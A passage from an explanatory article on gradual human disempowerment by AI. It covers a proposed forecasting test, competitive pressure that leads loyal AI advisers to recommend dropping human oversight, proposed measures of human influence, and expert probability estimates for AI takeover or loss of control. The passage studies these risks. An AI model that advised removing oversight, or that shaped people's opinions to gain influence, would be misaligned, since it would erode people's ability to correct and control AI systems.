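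People would need some way to tell whether such warnings were reliable. Duvenaud is developing a test with Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's GPT models. They plan to train a language model only on text written before 1930, ask it to predict the headlines of 1940, and compare its predictions with what newspapers printed. Once they found a method of questioning the model that produced good predictions about the past, they could use it with a current model to predict the headlines of 2035. If this succeeds, people would have evidence of how well an adviser predicts events before they had to rely on its predictions.

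The usual reply is that loyal systems still compete on behalf of their users. In the two-firm game, a perfectly loyal AI would advise each firm to drop human oversight. The advice would be honest and correct, but both firms would end up worse off if they both followed it. Duvenaud expects much the same to happen to governments. Politicians may promise to keep people involved in decisions, then find that they can't do so without falling behind rival countries that automate.

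An agreement that binds both firms would be better, and a good adviser could suggest one. AI might make such agreements easier to reach by negotiating quickly and checking whether each side complies. Loyal advisers would therefore help most if they could also trust one another, because otherwise they would mostly speed up the race between their users.

Advisers would also differ in quality. Irwin and colleagues point to research on "agentic inequality", meaning unequal access to good AI agents. If a tenant has a free assistant and her landlord has the best system on the market, the landlord will usually win, even if both assistants are perfectly loyal. Kulveit and colleagues want developers to build AI delegates that can represent people while remaining competitive. They also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning whether a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems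 serves human values, not just whether each system serves its user.

### Measuring human influence

All these safeguards would work better if people could tell how much influence they still had. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring human and AI influence over the economy, culture and politics separately, and agreeing on warning signs. They also recommend rules that require human oversight, higher taxes on revenue from AI, stronger democratic procedures and social norms that favour human decisions. Duvenaud says that one of his co-authors, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with others on a "Gradual Disempowerment Index".

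| What to measure | Who suggests it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI influence over the economy, culture and politics | Kulveit and colleagues | People may keep formal roles after they stop making decisions |
| How many people AI needs to keep running | Cotra and Lee | The workers may be essential but only follow instructions |
| How much AI research would slow if a leading company lost all its technical staff | Planned Obsolescence | A company can only estimate this without actually dismissing them |
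| Number, cost and durability of humanoid robots | Cotra and Lee | Specialised machines may replace people first |

Cotra once defined full automation of AI research as the point at which progress at the leading company would slow by less than 25% without its technical staff, although she calls the threshold arbitrary. Her definition is useful because it is based on what would change if people were absent. Employment figures don't measure this, and Duvenaud doubts that the share of people with jobs is the right thing to track.

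Influence is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened if people had wanted something else. If voters want houses and the government builds them, it may be responding to the voters or may have other reasons. A better test would check whether policy followed when public opinion changed. Even that test could fail if AI systems had shaped both the opinions and the policy. Duvenaud considers these problems very hard, partly because someone first has to define what it means for a group to want something.

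### How likely do experts think it is?

Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By doom he means the destruction of almost everything he values, which need not involve human extinction. He would count a future in which someone had forced people to become poor digital copies that nobody ever ran. He would probably also count a world of fairly interesting machines if his family and most other people had died.

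Duvenaud's very high estimate depends heavily on those values. When Wiblin asked what it would be if he thought a lively future of competing machines was good in itself, Duvenaud lowered it to between 5% and 10%, without changing what he expects to happen. The remaining risk would be that one power took permanent control and imposed the wrong values.

The estimate also includes the risk of a sudden loss of control, not just gradual disempowerment. Wiblin asked him to divide the risk between the two, but he gave only a total. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people lose some influence gradually, and then developers fail to control an AI system or one takes over quickly. He describes himself as an amateur in the social sciences and has invited historians, economists and sociologists to improve on his analysis.

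Other experts give much lower figures or none. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Most of the researchers had published at leading AI conferences, but that doesn't mean they are good at forecasting politics, and they answered before the systems of 2026 existed. Christiano's estimate of roughly 50% is conditional and concerns a different event, an AI takeover. Millidge expects people to lose most of their economic power but to live much better than today for decades or even centuries. Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described, and 80,000 Hours is too uncertain to give a number.
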